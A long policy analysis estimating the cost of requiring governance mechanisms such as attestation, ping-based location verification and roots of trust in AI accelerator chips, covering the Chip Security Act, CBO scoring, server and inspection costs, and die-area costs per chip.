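# What it would cost to require governance mechanisms in every AI chip

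## What a universal mandate would require, and from whom

An AI accelerator is a chip built to run AI computations quickly. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known example, but Google's tensor processing units and many startups' chips do the same work with different layouts. Developers train the largest AI models on tens of thousands of these chips at a time. Unlike programs, chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship and install. Some lawmakers and researchers have therefore proposed putting controls into the hardware. These controls, called governance mechanisms, are functions in or on a chip that let someone verify or restrict where or how people use it. A mechanism might report the chip's location, prove which software the chip is running, or stop the chip when a licence expires.

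Most of these proposals focus on Nvidia. A universal mandate would bind every accelerator vendor, whatever its size, chip architecture or market. The vendor is the company that designs the chip and puts its name on it; most vendors hire a contract manufacturer to make it. Nvidia could spread the expense over a very large number of chips, but a startup with one product and a few thousand sales could not, so the cost of a universal mandate cannot be inferred from what Nvidia would pay.

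### Keys, secure boot and attestation

A report from a chip is useful only if nobody can forge it. Chip designers rely on public-key cryptography to prevent forgery. The chip signs messages with a secret number, its private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The private key must never leave the chip, so designers keep it in a root of trust, a small protected block that also checks the firmware the chip starts with. Firmware is the low-level software that runs the hardware.

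Secure boot is the checking part of that job. When the chip powers on, the root of trust runs a short program permanently built into the silicon. It reads the firmware from memory, computes its hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the firmware does) and checks the vendor's signature on it. If the signature is valid, the firmware starts and usually checks the next layer of software in the same way; otherwise, the chip stays off.

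Attestation reports the result of secure boot to an outsider. A server sends the chip a random number, and the chip combines it with the fingerprint of its running firmware, signs the pair and sends it back. The signature shows which chip responded and what firmware it was running, and the random number shows that the response isn't a recording of an earlier one. Secure boot alone protects the owner but gives an outsider no information. Attestation also depends on secure boot, because without it the correctly signed statement could come from firmware that anyone might have altered.

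These mechanisms work only if each chip has its own key. Installing and recording the keys, which engineers call provisioning, happens during manufacture or testing. The equipment used must be secure, because anyone who copies the keys can impersonate the chips. The vendor must then keep the records, and usually run a service that answers queries against them, for as long as the chips are in use. An estimate that counts only the circuit will therefore be too low, because it leaves out the cost of provisioning each chip and the yearly cost of maintaining the records and any query service.

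### Three levels of mandate

Proposals for a mandate differ so much in what they require of the hardware that a single cost estimate would mean little, so it helps to sort them into three levels.

A software-level mandate is one that vendors can meet with software, firmware or inspections on existing chips. The usual example is ping-based location verification, in which a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre cover roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the reply cannot have come over fibre from more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Using several servers narrows down the chip's location. The vendor must write and test the firmware, run or rent the servers, and follow up on chips that fail to answer. Nvidia already sells similar software. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip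 Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company has said it will require customers outside the United States that rent out computing power to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

A root-of-trust mandate requires each chip to hold a protected identity and be able to attest to it. With a public register of accelerators, for example, data centres could prove their holdings by having every chip sign a challenge. A vendor whose chips already contain a root of trust would need little more than a common message format and access for verifiers. A vendor without one would have to design or license the block, fit it into the chip, write boot firmware around it, set up provisioning, and perhaps obtain a security certification.

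An enforcement-hardware mandate calls for new circuits or enclosures that can limit or stop the chip's use. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, has a plan that may require such hardware. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Foster intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. A vendor could build a weak version of that check in firmware. To resist an owner who has physical access to the chip and wants to remove the check, the vendor would have to add a circuit that blocks or slows the chip when it has no valid licence, a clock or counter that the owner cannot wind back, and a casing that resists tampering or leaves a trace of it. Someone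 would also have to issue licences without interruption for years. A fault in any of these parts or in the licensing could shut down a customer's machine, so the system would need more testing.

The boundary between the levels differs by vendor. If the key that signs a chip's reply to a ping sits in ordinary memory, a smuggler can copy it to a computer in the permitted country and have that computer answer. A law requiring ping-based verification would therefore mostly mean a firmware update for companies whose chips have a root of trust to protect the key, but it would require other companies to add one, unless the regulator accepts inspections instead.

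### The Chip Security Act

The nearest real proposal is the US House's *Chip Security Act*, a bill against the smuggling of AI chips to China. The text that Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025 gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before its export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical safeguard, but it had to use techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment. Because 180 days is too short to design and manufacture a new chip, this first stage was in effect a software-level mandate.

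In the bill's second stage, Commerce was to study further mechanisms within a year, including ways to verify a chip's workload and to change how a chip functions after someone has acquired it illicitly. Commerce would then have had two years to require whichever mechanisms it judged appropriate, which could have led to enforcement hardware. The bill called for a cost analysis of these later mechanisms but not of the location check.

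On 26 March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to send a revised version of the bill to the full House. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. The deadline is now one year, and location pings are now one of about four options, with Commerce deciding which to require. The others include periodic on-site audits and attestations. In the bill, an "attestation" is a company's formal declaration that it can account for its chips, and unlike attestation in chip design, it need not involve cryptography.

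An audit or a declaration requires no change to the chip, so the committee's version is far less burdensome for vendors than the 2025 text. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits give a cheating data centre time to move the evidence, and argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice. The objection is sound, but surprise inspections take more staff and travel than scheduled ones, so some of what vendors save on engineering would be offset by higher inspection costs for someone else.

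A third version is an amendment to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered by Huizenga and dated 28 June, would have Commerce study costs before imposing any mandate. The department would assess the possible mechanisms, including "an analysis of the potential costs", and report to Congress within 210 days. It would propose regulations within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. Commerce could vary the requirement by region and by company. It could also waive the requirement where it unduly burdened American competitiveness, provided the department first sent Congress a detailed quantitative case.

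The amendment also lists things it does not direct Commerce to do, two of which matter for cost. Commerce need not require a mechanism that may hinder the chip's functions, such as a kill switch, or a location check that involves physical changes to hardware. It is less clear whether Commerce could still require either on its own initiative, because the same list leaves the department's other export-control powers intact, and a later stage allows it to require "enhanced" mechanisms. The list also exempts companies that only fabricate chips for others, so the duty falls on the designer.

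By early December 2026 the Act was close to passage. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported in July that it was in the manager's amendment to the Senate's defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that his was the last approval the measures needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the Act and two other chip bills in the package. As of 4 December Congress had not released the final text, so nobody outside the negotiations could say whether it kept the cost analysis, the choice of methods or the language about hardware changes.

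Industry has resisted even this. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America quotes Foster, who cosponsors the Act, as saying that Nvidia's representatives responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm the remark, so it is weak evidence. Even if accurate, it shows only that one very large company could comply. The trade group also represents smaller companies, so both statements could be honest.

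### Who falls outside the Act

The Act falls far short of a universal mandate. It covers only chips that leave the United States, and the June amendment explicitly exempts chips inside the country. It is also limited to certain export-control classes, chiefly 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them, and these classes depend on performance. The Commerce Department's October 2023 rule set the main threshold at a "total processing performance" of 4,800. This score is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operations. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is roughly 15,800 (990 × 16). A chip a quarter as fast would score just under 4,000 and fall below the main threshold, although lower thresholds cover some chips with high performance for their area.

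The June amendment narrows the scope further by excluding central processing units, chips that route network traffic, and chips not designed or marketed for data centres.

Consider who escapes. A startup that sells only to American customers has no mechanism to install, and neither does a company that makes accelerators for cameras or cars. A university group that publishes an open design and exports nothing is in the same position. A universal mandate would take in the two companies at once, and the university's design as soon as someone built and sold it. These are also the organisations with the fewest chips over which to spread a fixed cost, so experience with the Chip Security Act, if it passes, will reveal little about the hardest cases. (EU product law comes nearer in reach, since it binds manufacturers of every size that sell there.)

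The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has reviewed over 900 AI chip products, which gives some idea of how many a universal rule might affect. Fewer redesigns would be needed, because vendors often sell one piece of silicon as several products with different memory, speed or packaging, and they pay for a root of trust once per design. If each design were sold as three products on average, 900 products would require 300 redesigns, and vendors that reuse one security block across a whole range would have less work still. But a loosely worded law might also cover the small accelerators inside phone and laptop processors, which would increase the number.

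### What the official estimate covers

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, published its estimate for the committee's version in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (1 May 2026). CBO expects the Act to add work for ten full-time employees at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. At an average of $240,000 each, that comes to $2.4 million a year. CBO's yearly figures start at $1 million in 2026, reach $3 million in 2031, and total $12 million.

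This is the cost to the government. CBO also finds a private-sector mandate that would cost less than $214 million, the 2026 threshold in the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act. Under that law, CBO tells Congress when a bill would impose large costs on businesses or on state and local governments. The estimate does not establish that chip companies would spend less than $214 million on compliance.

CBO does not treat a new condition for obtaining or keeping an export licence as a mandate, because exporters of advanced AI chips already need a licence and the law gives them no presumption that they will get one. It counts requirements for chip security mechanisms among these conditions. If Commerce made a $50 million redesign a condition of every export licence, CBO's count of mandate costs would not change. The mandate that CBO did find is much smaller. It would require companies that need no licence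 but take part in producing, selling or transferring advanced chips to give Commerce information on request. CBO expects them to have that information readily available.

A universal mandate would be treated differently because a vendor needs no export licence to sell a chip within the United States. A duty attached to that sale would look like an ordinary private-sector mandate, and CBO would have to judge whether its cost passed the $214 million threshold. Chip engineering costs could pass it quickly, since the threshold is only about $713,000 per design across the 300 designs in the example above.

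### The burden per chip

Since the official figure leaves out the engineering, anyone who wants to know what a mandate would cost a vendor has to build the estimate up from its parts:

**burden per chip = added unit cost + (one-time cost ÷ chips sold) + (cost of delay ÷ chips sold)**

The added unit cost is what the vendor spends on each chip for extra silicon, provisioning and a more expensive package. It also includes running costs such as location servers, calculated as the yearly cost per chip multiplied by the years of service. The one-time cost is what the vendor spends once per design on design work, testing and certification. The cost of delay is the profit the vendor loses if the mechanism delays the chip's release.

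"Chips sold" means sales over the life of the design or, for a company that builds accelerators for its own data centres, chips installed. Under an export-only rule, a vendor that fits the mechanism only to exported chips divides by the number of those chips, which is smaller than its total sales.

Some invented round numbers show how the formula behaves. Take a chip that sells for $20,000, with an added unit cost of $5, a one-time cost of $10 million and a delay that costs $5 million. A vendor that sells a million chips bears $5 + $10 + $5 = $20 on each, or 0.1% of the price. A vendor that sells 10,000 bears $5 + $1,000 + $500 = $1,505, or 7.5%. The chip and the mechanism are the same in both cases. (In practice the large vendor would lose far more than $5 million from the same delay, so the gap between the two would be somewhat narrower.)

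Whether 7.5% is too much depends on what buyers, vendors and governments will put up with. Petrie and Aarne (2025), who study hardware mechanisms for AI governance, offer a rough guess. An added cost of 1–2% is acceptable in typical circumstances, 5% if regulation needs it, and 20% with high-level support. Turning the formula round gives the sales that a vendor in the invented example would need in order to stay within each limit:

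| Limit on added cost | Allowance on a $20,000 chip | Chips the vendor must sell |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200 | about 77,000 |
| 2% | $400 | about 38,000 |
| 5% | $1,000 | about 15,000 |
| 20% | $4,000 | about 3,800 |

The percentages are judgements, and the range is wide enough that almost any mechanism could be unacceptable under a 2% limit and acceptable under a 20% one. The table expresses them as shares of the selling price. For a chip that sells at four times its production cost, 2% of the price is 8% of the production cost, so the same limit allows a larger percentage increase in production cost for a vendor with high margins than for one with thin margins.

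## How much can be met without new silicon

Redesigning the chip could be the largest one-time cost, so an estimate should first establish whether the vendor needs to do it. Location verification is the requirement closest to becoming law, and a vendor whose chips already have a root of trust can meet it without new hardware.

### How a ping check works

The usual starting point is *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published in 2024. An unsigned proposal with the same title builds on it and breaks the method into seven steps.

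An operator installs or rents servers, known as landmarks, at undisputed locations. The landmarks ping one another, and because the operator knows how far apart they are, it can work out how delay relates to distance on the region's networks. The chip's owner then sets the firewall to let pings through. The chip identifies itself by signing a message with its private key, and a landmark checks the signature against a certificate that the vendor issued when it made the chip. Each landmark in range times a series of exchanges with the chip, typically 20, and keeps the fastest, because congestion can only slow a reply. The system converts the times into distances and works out the region where the chip could be. It repeats the measurement over hours or days so that one odd reading doesn't trigger an investigation.

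Most accelerators can't run this exchange alone, so the ordinary processor in the same server handles the network connection and relays the messages. This is safe as long as that processor can't produce the signatures itself, because the added delay only makes the chip look farther away.

IAPS gives an example with a landmark in Osaka. A signal from a chip in a Tokyo data centre takes 4.665 milliseconds one way. At 200 kilometres per millisecond, the chip is at most 933 kilometres from Osaka, and IAPS concludes that it is not plausibly in China. If the buyer resells the chip to a company in Shanghai, the signal takes 24.24 milliseconds and the limit grows to 4,848 kilometres. That limit no longer rules out China, which gives an investigator a reason to ask about the chip, although it doesn't prove that the chip is there.

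Slowing the replies therefore doesn't help a smuggler, but speeding them up might. Privately leased fibre avoids the public internet's queues and detours, so a distant chip can look nearer to a system calibrated on ordinary traffic. IAPS roughly estimates that a private strand from Kaliningrad to Gdańsk would cost $7,800–$117,000 a month. Standard fibre can't beat the limit of 200 kilometres per millisecond, but a radio or laser link can, because signals cross open air at about 300. If the operator used the higher speed as the limit, no link could make a chip look nearer than it is. However, the circle for the honest chip in Tokyo would grow to about 1,400 kilometres (4.665 × 300), enough to include Shanghai.

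IAPS expects that such a strict limit would often fail to clear chips in legitimate places, perhaps more than half the time. Each failure requires a closer landmark or a person to investigate, so a regulator that demands more security also raises the running cost.

### What the chip must already have

Above all, the chip needs a unique key in protected storage. It also needs a way to receive challenges and return signed answers, and the host machine needs software to communicate with the landmarks. According to IAPS, the chip doesn't need a precise clock of its own because the landmarks can do the timing.

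The speed of signing matters too, because the round trip measured by the landmark includes signing time as well as travel time. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance, so a security block that takes 10 milliseconds to sign would add 1,000 kilometres, enough to spoil the Tokyo reading. The operator could subtract the signing time if it were steady and well documented. But engineers had little reason to make a block fast if they designed it only to check firmware at start-up, so a vendor should measure the signing time before assuming that its existing hardware is adequate.

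A rule that made chips disable themselves in the wrong country would require much more from the hardware, because each chip would have to determine its own location. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus describes how an owner could defeat the check by putting the chip in a private data centre and impersonating the servers it tries to reach. The chip would then appear to be a few milliseconds from a trusted machine. Best proposes authenticating the servers too, using a security processor that can run a full set of network software while the chip boots. IAPS adds that such a chip might need a reliable clock to measure the time since it last passed the check. Many existing chips may lack the processor, the clock or both, so a location verification law could require either a firmware update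 or a new chip, depending on its terms.

### What the servers cost

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It expected to need "several dozen" landmark servers at most, at prices it called extremely tentative: $1,500–$3,000 to set up each server and $2,000–$6,500 a year to keep it running. With 36 servers, set-up would cost $54,000–$108,000 and upkeep $72,000–$234,000 a year, or $270,000–$810,000 over three years. At the top prices, the total would stay under $1 million for three years but slightly exceed it in the fourth.

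According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, IAPS now estimates that 100–500 new servers would be needed, at roughly $25,000 a year each. The total of $2.5–$12.5 million a year is more than ten times the upkeep in the earlier estimate.

Much of the gap comes from the number of servers, or landmarks, which depends on how precisely the operator wants to locate the chip. The 2024 design only has to show that a chip is not in a restricted country, so a few landmarks can cover a whole continent if that continent is far from China and Russia. The later design puts landmarks near the world's major data centres. The unsigned proposal cites research that located machines to within about 100 kilometres using 80 landmarks in Europe, and similar research in the United States that used 450.

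In the later estimate, each server also costs about four to twelve times as much to run. Transformer gives no breakdown of the $25,000, though security may explain part of it. IAPS recommends locked racks and stripped-down software for landmarks, and cites a study in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift a chip's apparent position by about 700 kilometres. The higher figure may be too pessimistic, however. Transformer points out that a demonstration with Nvidia's H100 chips ran on rented Google cloud servers, which suggests that operators could avoid some of the expense of new machines.

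The next table shows each yearly cost per chip in service, assuming one vendor pays for the whole network. It leaves out the 2024 design's set-up cost, which would add a one-time $11–$22 per chip for the smaller fleet.

| Network | Cost per year | Per chip per year, 1,000,000 chips | Per chip per year, 5,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 servers at IAPS's 2024 prices | $72,000–$234,000 | $0.07–$0.23 | $14–$47 |
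| 100 servers at $25,000 | $2.5 million | $2.50 | $500 |
| 500 servers at $25,000 | $12.5 million | $12.50 | $2,500 |

If the chips stay in service for five years, the larger networks cost the big vendor $12.50–$62.50 per chip, at most 0.3% of a $20,000 selling price. They cost the small vendor $2,500–$12,500 per chip, or 12.5–62.5% of the selling price. For a mandate that requires only knowing which country a chip is in, the first row gives the better estimate, and even the small vendor could afford that cost.

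None of these figures includes the firmware. Transformer gives "less than a million dollars" as the cost of the firmware update, but IAPS itemises only server costs, so a careful estimate should count the engineering separately. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a former firmware engineer at Intel, told AI Frontiers that he didn't think it would be much work for Nvidia (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2025). If the job took, say, five engineers a year, at $300,000 each including overheads, it would cost $1.5 million, or $1.50 per chip for the large vendor and $300 for the small one. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that a systematic rollout could take as little as six months, whereas a major change to a chip's architecture typically takes two to three years.

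### Whether vendors could share the servers

The method allows a landmark to serve chips from more than one company, and capacity is not a constraint. If five landmarks each timed 20 exchanges a day with every chip, a million chips would generate 100 million exchanges a day, or about 1,160 a second. Spread across 100 servers, that is about 12 a second each, far fewer than an ordinary server can handle. Adding a startup's 5,000 chips would cost the network's operator almost nothing.

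If a startup joined a network that already covered a million chips and paid in proportion to its number of chips, it would owe about $2.50–$12.50 per chip a year instead of $500–$2,500. Its total bill would be $12,000–$62,000 a year. Sharing a network would help small vendors more than any other design choice in a location mandate.

For this to work, vendors would have to agree on a common message format and find an operator they all trust. Nvidia could run the network for everyone, but its landmarks would then record where its rivals' customers keep their chips. A neutral company could run it instead, and GeoComply's *Location verification for export controls* already advertises location checks to exporters. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the exporter or an independent auditor could carry out verification,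 though BIS has no system for accrediting auditors yet. If BIS ran the landmarks, the smallest version of the later design would cost about as much as the bureau's ten extra staff, whom the Congressional Budget Office expects to cost $2.4 million a year. Taxpayers would then pay for the servers, and each vendor would pay for little beyond the firmware.

### Pings compared with inspections

For a vendor whose chips can't sign a reply, inspections are the alternative to new silicon. The most thorough comparison of inspections and ping-based verification is a 2026 study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, the Georgetown research centre. Tavenner (2026) interviews Feldgoise about it in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The team reviewed five kinds of method: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes GPS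 and pings. They judged whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling the cost of pings and physical inspections and how many diverted chips each could be expected to detect. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. Because this held across so many combinations of assumptions, it probably doesn't depend on one doubtful number, though it could depend on something that every scenario has in common. The team nonetheless sees serious limitations in pings and recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on suspicious readings.

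Avellar, writing for IAPS, reaches a similar view through different reasoning. Pings give almost real-time information at relatively low cost but reveal little while a chip is in transit or in a warehouse. On-site visits are effective but labour-intensive, so they suit high-risk exports. Avellar is more willing than the CSET team to use video inspections, despite the risk that a cheat could stage the scene or generate the footage with AI.

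CSET's measure is chips detected per dollar. A vendor choosing how to comply will look at the cost per chip sold, and on that measure the order can reverse. Take the small vendor with 5,000 chips, spread over 20 sites, and suppose that an inspector visits each site once a year for $10,000. Those are invented figures, but they give $200,000 a year, or $200 per chip over five years:

| Five-year cost for a vendor with 5,000 chips | Firmware | Servers or visits | Total per chip | Share of a $20,000 price |
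|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own network of 100–500 servers | $300 | $2,500–$12,500 | $2,800–$12,800 | 14–64% |
| Its share of a common network | $300 | $12–$62 | $312–$362 | 1.6–1.8% |
| Yearly site visits | none | $200 | $200 | 1% |

For the vendor with a million chips, a network of its own costs $14–$64 per chip over the same period, including firmware. Yearly visits would still cost $200 per chip if its sites were the same size as the startup's, because the number of visits grows with the number of sites. Pings therefore suit large vendors, while inspections may suit small ones. But a smuggler could move chips unseen in the months between visits, so inspections are less useful to the regulator than regular pings. CSET recommends that BIS initially accept any method that meets its four criteria, which would let a small vendor use inspections while it prepared a chip that could sign.

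### What Fleet Intelligence has settled

The strongest evidence that location checks can work on existing chips comes from Nvidia, whose trade association had cast doubt on them. Nvidia introduced its Fleet Intelligence software in December 2025. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised sites. On 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that GPU-rental companies ("neoclouds") outside the United States must track their GPUs' locations, it said that the software covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

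The tool is free (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), so its price doesn't show what it costs Nvidia. Even a network of 500 servers at $25,000 each would cost only $125 a year per chip if it served 100,000 chips. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery, so it isn't relying on software alone.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that Nvidia's announcement gives no start date, list of chip models or total number of GPUs in service, so nobody can tell what share of Nvidia's chips the tool covers. Voltgrid also cites a Tech Times report that Nvidia supports the tool's attestation only on its recent Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs.

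That restriction is surprising, because the demonstration on the older H100 shows that it could identify itself well enough for a ping check. Most likely, the H100 has the necessary hardware but the vendor has not chosen to write and maintain software for it. A mandate limited to new sales would avoid this problem. One that also covered chips already in service would require vendors to support older models or send inspectors.

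The Semiconductor Industry Association and Representative Foster disagree about whether chip tracking is feasible. Foster's claim that Nvidia privately called it doable is unconfirmed, but other evidence also suggests that it is feasible. Before the 2025 bill, independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed with Foster that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the technology. AI Frontiers reports that by May 2025 Nvidia had acknowledged that it would be technically feasible to develop a system for sending limited data, including location. Nvidia now has a working product on more than 100,000 GPUs, so it can hardly argue that the basic function is infeasible on its recent chips.

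The association's complaint that the mandates are "untested" has more merit. Fleet Intelligence runs on machines whose operators have agreed to install it, and a smuggler would not agree. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America. Voltgrid adds that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

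Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, and that a chip's location means little without context. For example, a GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company's local customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The second point is right. A ping shows roughly where a chip is, not who is using it, and better timing won't change that. The feasibility claim is weaker. Checking that a chip is still in its permitted country doesn't require continuous tracking, and the traffic calculation above suggests that daily checks on a million chips would be easy to run.

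### Which other vendors have the parts

This evidence does not show that other companies could comply as cheaply as Nvidia, whose hardware is the best documented. IAPS points to a security processor in Nvidia's GPUs, code-named Peregrine, and to the H100's trusted execution environment, a protected area that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine. Petrie adds that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the secret key is on the chip itself, where it would be hard to remove.

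IAPS is less sure about AMD, whose GPUs it says "likely" include a security processor that could do the job. If they do, AMD's cost would resemble Nvidia's, except that AMD would spread the cost of the firmware over fewer chips.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reports that, according to two sources cited by Reuters, Google's parent, Alphabet, uses similar technology to locate its TPUs across its data centres and guard against theft. This suggests that tracking isn't limited to Nvidia's hardware. But a company checking on chips in its own buildings can trust its own records and servers. To satisfy a regulator, each TPU would need a key that Google's staff couldn't copy.

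IAPS's survey doesn't cover Amazon, Cerebras, Tenstorrent or the many smaller vendors. Their chips may still have the parts, so anyone making an estimate for one of these companies has to consult its technical documents. Those documents should show whether each chip leaves the factory with its own key, whether the host machine can read that key, and whether the chip will sign a fresh random number on request. The vendor also has to publish certificates, or outsiders can't check the signature.

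A security chip elsewhere in the server can only partly substitute for a key in the accelerator itself. Its signature shows where the server is, but somebody could unplug the accelerator and ship it abroad while the server kept responding to location checks. A vendor whose accelerator has no key would have to tie the accelerator to the server, rely on inspections, or put a key in its next chip.

Installing the key can be expensive for a cheap product. In 2020 the chipmaker Infineon studied adding location tracking by having a subcontractor do the final programming and testing in secure rooms. Erik Wood, its senior director of cryptography and product security, told Semiconductor Engineering that this would have turned a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one, partly because of minimum quantities and the higher rate for the rooms and machines. Infineon relied instead on a key it installs at its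 own factory. An extra $3 would add little to the cost of a $20,000 accelerator, but a universal mandate might also cover the inexpensive accelerators in cameras and cars.

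## Die area and cost per chip

If a mandate requires new circuits, the silicon for the mechanisms discussed here would cost roughly $0.10–$40 per chip on a large accelerator. Lost performance and enclosures that make repairs difficult could cost far more, but both are much harder to estimate.

### From gates to dollars

Engineers often give a circuit's size in gates, because its gate count varies much less from factory to factory than its area does. A gate is a basic logic circuit, counted here as four transistors. Multiplying the gate count by four gives the number of transistors. Dividing that by the number of transistors per square millimetre gives the area, and multiplying the area by the cost per square millimetre gives the circuit's cost.

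The H100 has 80 billion transistors on a die (the piece of silicon) of about 800 mm², or 100 million per mm². A factory makes many dies at once on a 300 mm disc called a wafer, so the cost of each die depends partly on the price of the wafer. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, doesn't publish its prices. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, gives a median estimate of $18,500 for a 4 nm wafer, with a range of $16,000–$20,000, but its data end in 2025. According to Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes*, TSMC has since raised prices for its 7 nm process and everything newer, apparently by 5–10%. So $20,000 is a reasonable estimate of the current price.

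The number of dies on a wafer is approximately:

**dies per wafer = πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S)**

Here *d* is the usable diameter of the wafer and *S* is the area of one die. The second term allows for the incomplete dies around the edge. If the outer 3 mm is unusable, as Epoch AI assumes, *d* is 294 mm and about 62 dies of 800 mm² fit. For the dies in Nvidia's B200, Epoch AI estimates that 40–70% are free of disabling defects (the yield), with a central value of 60%. At 60%, a wafer gives 37 good dies, which cost about $540 each.

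As a check, the same method gives about $920 for the B200's two dies at the $17,000 wafer price Epoch AI used. The published figure in Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* is $900.

An 800 mm² die costs $540, an average of $0.67 per mm². Adding a circuit costs more than this per mm² because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect and wastes more of the wafer's edge. If defects fall at random, enlarging the die from 800 to 801 mm² adds about $1.14. The factory then mounts the die beside its memory, and a failure at that stage destroys both. At an 80% packaging success rate, the middle of Epoch AI's 65–95% range for the B200, the extra square millimetre costs $1.43 per working chip.

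The estimates below round this up to **$1.50 per mm²**. The rate rises in proportion to the wafer price. *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) relays a report of a 5–10% increase in 2027, with another 10–15% for customers that want more capacity than they originally planned. Even a $30,000 wafer would bring the rate to only about $2.25 per mm².

### A root of trust

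Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia founded Caliptra in 2022 to provide a common root of trust with a design that anyone can inspect. According to *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), the complete version 2.1 has 1,640,145 gates, or about 6.6 million transistors, which is 0.008% of the number in an H100. The logic would occupy 0.066 mm² and cost about $0.10. About 62% of the logic is cryptographic circuits and the hardware that stores and moves keys. The rest includes small processors and the connections to the host chip.

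A gate count leaves out memory, which the block needs for its boot program and firmware. If we assume half a megabyte of on-chip memory, which normally uses six transistors per bit, the memory would contain 25 million transistors, nearly four times as many as the logic. The logic and memory together would make up 0.04% of an H100, or 0.32 mm², and cost about $0.48. The real area is probably somewhat smaller, because memory cells pack more tightly than logic.

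The gate count also excludes the random-number source and the fuses, which are one-time switches that hold the chip's key. The random-number source can be as small as 70 transistors in one published design, though vendors usually add circuits to test its output. Fuses shrink less than ordinary logic on newer processes because programming them takes a high voltage. Many chips already have fuses for other purposes, and on those chips the vendor would enlarge an existing array.

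*Caliptra*, an article in the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, supports a total of about this size. An engineer on the project told the newsletter that the original Caliptra block took up well under 1 mm² on a 7 nm process. Version 2.1 added cryptography that can withstand quantum computers, so the current block may be larger, though moving it to 4 nm would shrink it. A cautious estimate is 1 mm², which costs $1.50.

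Another design shows that counting only the control logic can greatly underestimate die area. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a security module for private computation that occupies 0.384 mm² at 7 nm, or 0.046% of the area of Nvidia's A100. An arithmetic unit accounts for 61% of the area that the module adds to an earlier design, and a 256 KB memory accounts for 23%. The logic that enforces the security policy accounts for only 6%, so an estimate of the added area based on that logic alone would be more than 15 times too low. A mandate that seems to require one simple check could likewise need much more area than the logic for the check itself.

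A root of trust is the same size on every chip, so it takes up a larger share of a small one. By the method above, about 614 dies of 100 mm² fit on a wafer. At the same defect rate, 94% of them work, and each working die costs about $35. Adding a square millimetre costs about $0.40, less than on the large die, because small dies have fewer defects and waste less of the wafer.

| Size of the root of trust | Share of an 800 mm² die | Added cost | Share of a 100 mm² die | Added cost |
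|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.066 mm² (logic only) | 0.008% | $0.10 | 0.07% | $0.03 |
| 0.32 mm² (with assumed memory) | 0.04% | $0.48 | 0.32% | $0.13 |
| 1 mm² (cautious figure) | 0.125% | $1.50 | 1% | $0.40 |

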